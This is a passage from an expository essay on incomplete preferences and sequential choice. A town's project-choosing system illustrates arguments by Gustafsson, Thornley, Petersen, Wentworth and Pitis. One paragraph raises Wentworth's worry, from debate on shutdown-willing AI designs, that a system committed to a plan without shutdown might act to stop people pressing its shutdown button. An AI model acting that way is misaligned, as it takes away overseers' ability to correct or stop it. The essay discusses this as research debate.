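- Only the options an agent can still reach affect whether its choice is rational.
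- If a series of choices is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences aren't, at least one choice in the series is irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational now doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact do later.
- Preferences are irrational if they would force an agent into exploitation in some possible situation, however unlikely.

Gustafsson uses several of these to defend the caution itself. Swapping P+ for L on Monday and then L for P on Tuesday is irrational, so one of the two swaps must be irrational. It can't be Tuesday's, because P+ is no longer available by then and L isn't better than P. Monday's swap must therefore be irrational, even if the system would have kept L on Tuesday.

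The argument depends most on the premise about options that are still within reach. Without it, the system could refuse L− at offer 4 because it had already turned down L. Refusing offer 3 would then be safe, and the argument would fail.

### Remembering what the town gave up

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) proposes a rule of this kind, under which the system never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After Monday's swap, the rule forbids P, because P is worse than P+. In the contractor's series, it forbids P− after the system has refused P, and L− after it has refused L. The system can safely refuse offer 1 and finish with either P+ or L.

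The rule never requires the system to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it looks ahead. Suppose the system gave up P+ and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than P+, so the system has to choose Z. This goes against its preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than P+. A system that looked ahead would have seen that Y and Z were both worse than P+, and wouldn't have given P+ up.

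The rule can fail when something unexpected happens. If the library plan fell through after Monday and only P and N remained, the rule would forbid both, so the system would have to suspend the rule and choose P. Thornley argues that this sort of loss reflects a lack of information, not a defect in the agent's preferences.

He also disputes a broader claim, common in work on AI safety, that "coherence theorems" prove an agent must maximise expected utility or else follow a strategy that is worse than another available one. He examines the theorems people cite and finds that none proves this. The expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives the axioms an agent must satisfy to count as maximising expected utility, including completeness, but it doesn't involve losses. The Complete Class Theorem does cover strategies that are worse than others, but it assumes completeness.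 Dutch book arguments, which use sure losses from bets, constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Gustafsson's arguments aren't theorems, because they need the premises above, and his arguments for the other axioms assume completeness.

Gustafsson had already considered a similar reply, in which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. He concedes that his argument would fail if rationality required this, but he doubts that it does. By offer 4, the town can no longer have L, so he sees no reason why having refused L should count against L−. His objection is reasonable against a theory of rationality but weak against a design for the town's system, because the designers only need a rule that prevents the loss without making the residents worse off, whether or not choosing L− would be irrational. Thornley's rule does that when the system knows which offers are coming.

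The rule requires the system to store the options it has turned down, although it can discard any that are worse than another stored option. If it has given up both P+ and P, it only needs to store P+, since anything worse than P is also worse than P+. The residents must also share one record. If Monday's and Tuesday's conversations use separate copies of the system without shared memory, together the copies can lose the bench even if neither breaks the rule.

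Two towns with the same preferences and the same options may therefore get different treatment. A town that gave up P+ for L must keep L when the contractor offers P, while a town that never had P+ may choose either L or P. The designers also have to decide when a series ends, because a park that last year's council turned down may have little to do with this year's budget.

### Does the rule fill the gaps after all?

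A system that must keep L when someone offers P behaves as if it preferred L. If enough choices had this effect, the system might end up acting on a complete ranking. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) examines this possibility using a rule for choosing plans. At each step, the system considers the plans that are acceptable at that point and excludes any that was worse than another of them at an earlier step.

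Petersen proves that an agent looking ahead with this rule is "invulnerable", meaning it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result also covers choices with uncertain outcomes. It requires only that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

Petersen argues that the rule doesn't fill the gaps in an agent's preferences when the agent knows which choices are coming. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have set out for the water. Similarly, the town's system could have planned at the start to keep P+ or to take L, and by sticking with L later it only carries out the plan it picked.

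Unexpected options can make the system treat incomparable projects as ranked. If P arrives as a surprise on Tuesday, an extended version of the rule still requires the system to keep L. Leaving N aside, however, the town's projects form two groups, parks and libraries, with comparisons only inside each group. For rankings with this structure and no chance events, Petersen proves that the system may always choose at least one option from each group. However many choices it has faced, it may still choose freely between the best park and the best library.

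The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected in a comment on Petersen's article that this only moves the completion to the start. In his view, the agent somehow picks a plan, then behaves as if it had a complete ranking that fits the plan. The dispute began with Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems willing to shut down. Wentworth worries that if a system initially settles on a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, it may then act to keep people from pressing it. Petersen replied that it matters which plans were acceptable at the start, because they show where the agent has no preference. In the town example, Petersen's result means the system can initially choose either project, but Ben can't expect it to stay neutral once it has picked the library.

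### Incomplete preferences as a committee

Wentworth had earlier defended incomplete preferences. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) models a system with such preferences as a committee whose members each have a complete ranking and can veto any change to the current state. If Ben and Chloe are the members, the committee compares options by the Pareto rule and keeps the status quo when the two disagree.

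This committee can't lose the bench, because Ben vetoes the swap from P+ to L, and it doesn't need to remember its earlier choices. Every change it accepts is an improvement for both members, so a series of changes can't leave them with something that both consider worse. However, as with any rule that favours the status quo, the result depends on where the town starts.

Vetoes can also cost both members a gain. Suppose the council will receive one of two proposals, each equally likely. One gives Ben 3 and costs Chloe 1, while the other gives Chloe 3 and costs Ben 1. Before they know which it will be, they can compare four policies:

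| Policy | Ben's expected gain | Chloe's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Veto whichever arrives | 0 | 0 |
| Accept whichever arrives | 1 | 1 |
| Accept only the one that helps Ben | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the one that helps Chloe | −0.5 | 1.5 |

If each party votes on the proposal when it arrives, whoever would lose from it vetoes it, and both get nothing. If they agree in advance to accept either proposal, each has an equal chance of gaining 3 or losing 1, so each expects (3 − 1)/2 = 1. This doesn't require an interpersonal comparison, because each expects to gain on their own scale.

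Wentworth changed his mind because of agreements like this. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes two friends choosing a pizza, whose preferences among three of the toppings have the same pattern as Ben's and Chloe's among P+, P and L. In the town's version, suppose there is a one-third chance that the council has planned P and can swap it for L, and a two-thirds chance that it has planned L and can swap it for P+. Ben vetoes the first swap and Chloe the second, so the town has a one-third chance of ending up with P and a two-thirds chance of ending up with L.

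If both gave up their vetoes, the chance of L would fall to one third, and Chloe might refuse the deal. Suppose instead that Ben gives up his veto and Chloe gives up hers only if a coin lands heads. The town then still gets L two thirds of the time and gets P+ instead of P the rest of the time, so both are better off. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a gain like this is available whenever an option and an improved version of it are both unranked against a third option, which is the pattern in the small-improvement test. They expect members to keep making such agreements until the committee acts on a single utility function, though they present this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof.

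### Making the agreement and keeping it

The members first have to agree on how likely the proposals are. In the example with gains of 3 and losses of 1, each person can expect to benefit from accepting whichever proposal comes up only if they think their own favourite has more than a one-in-four chance. Suppose both think there is an 80% chance that the proposal will be the one that helps Ben. Chloe would then expect to lose 0.2 under this agreement. If they instead toss a coin to decide whether to accept Ben's proposal when it comes up, and always accept Chloe's, he expects to gain 1 and she expects to gain 0.2.

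If each instead thinks the other's favourite has an 80% chance of arriving, no set of acceptance probabilities gives both an expected gain. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help, but agreement to such a bet can be spurious in the way Mongin warned about.

Ben and Chloe may also fail to agree on how to split the gains. Always accepting Ben's proposal and accepting Chloe's half the time would give him an expected 1.25 and her 0.25, which is still better for both than using their vetoes. If he insists on these terms and she refuses, both get zero.

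Once a proposal arrives, either Ben or Chloe has a reason to break the agreement. If it is Ben's favourite, Chloe can avoid a loss of 1 by restoring her veto. If the same lottery over proposals repeats and one broken promise ends the deal, she gains by keeping her word as long as she expects more than one further proposal. But if everyone knows which proposal is the last, whoever it hurts will veto it. Then there is no reason to honour the deal on the second-to-last proposal either, and so on back to the first. The council could avoid this by giving the system a binding policy, so that residents don't vote on each proposal.

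Ana doesn't face these problems if the two columns are her own two utility functions. Accepting either proposal scores higher than vetoing both on each function, so she already prefers to accept. A system that applied Petersen's rule to whole plans at the outset would also rule out vetoing both. If it then kept to its plan, it would get the gain without having to treat Ana as a committee.

The agreement also doesn't give the town a complete ranking. Accepting either proposal is consistent with ranking outcomes by a weighted sum of the two residents' gains, with equal weights or any others that give Ben between a quarter and three quarters of the total. Suppose a new proposal gives Ben 3 and takes 2 from Chloe. It is an improvement only if Ben's weight is above 0.4, and the agreement doesn't determine whether it is.

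Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion is more convincing for an agreement that covers every possible proposal. If the members can use lotteries and choose an undominated policy, that policy will maximise some weighted sum of their utilities, and the system will then act as if its ranking were complete, apart from ties. But the last three policies in the table are all undominated, and the vetoes don't determine which one the members should adopt. The members still have to settle the conflict between them, but only once, when they choose the policy.

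### When principals discount the future differently

Even principals with complete preferences can make a system inconsistent if some are more patient than others. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with a person torn between work and play, and the same numbers can be applied to the town. Each month the system pays for either a concert in the park or new library books. A concert is worth 0.5 to Ben, who values each month half as much as the one before. New books are worth 0.3 to Chloe, who values each month 90% as much as the one before. The system adds their values on a common scale.

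| Plan | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerts every month | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Books every month | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| One concert, then books | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Two concerts, then books | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is one concert followed by books for ever. In the first month, the prospect of a concert in the second is worth only 0.25 to Ben, while the prospect of books is worth 0.27 to Chloe. But when the second month comes, a system that adds up their values again compares 0.5 for a concert with 0.3 for books and pays for another concert. It does the same every month, and the town ends up with the worst plan in the table.

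To follow the best plan, the system has to carry the discounts forward by multiplying Ben's weight by 0.5 and Chloe's by 0.9 after the first month. The second month's comparison is then 0.25 against 0.27, so it buys books. The same weights could apply every month only if both people discounted at the same rate. Pitis proves a general version of this result. If the system satisfies the expected utility axioms and Pareto indifference, keeps to its earlier preferences about later actions, and gives every principal some influence whatever their discount rates, its combined reward must depend on history as well as the current state and action. One extra number per principal is enough to record the necessary history.

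Consistency puts Ben at a disadvantage. After ten months, his preferences count for less than 0.3% as much as Chloe's, although he enjoys a concert as much as ever. The plan resembles an advance agreement that gives him the first month and her the rest, and he has every reason to renegotiate it. More generally, Pitis points out that perfect consistency lets the preferences of the first period control all later periods.

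As a compromise, he suggests "historical discounting", in which the system repeatedly mixes the inherited weights with fresh ones. He tests it on a version of the work-and-play example in which the person gradually comes to prefer occasional play. With full consistency, the plan is worth 3.200 by the person's original standards, but the new preference never affects it. With fresh weights at every step, the plan is worth 2.635. Giving the inherited weights a 95% share yields 3.163, and after 23 periods of work the person starts to play once every ten periods. A small departure from consistency can therefore satisfy the original preferences almost as well.

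The designers would still have to choose that share and a discount rate for the combined preferences. The discount rate affects how quickly the inherited weights fade. Pitis treats the choice of rate as an ethical question and leaves it open.
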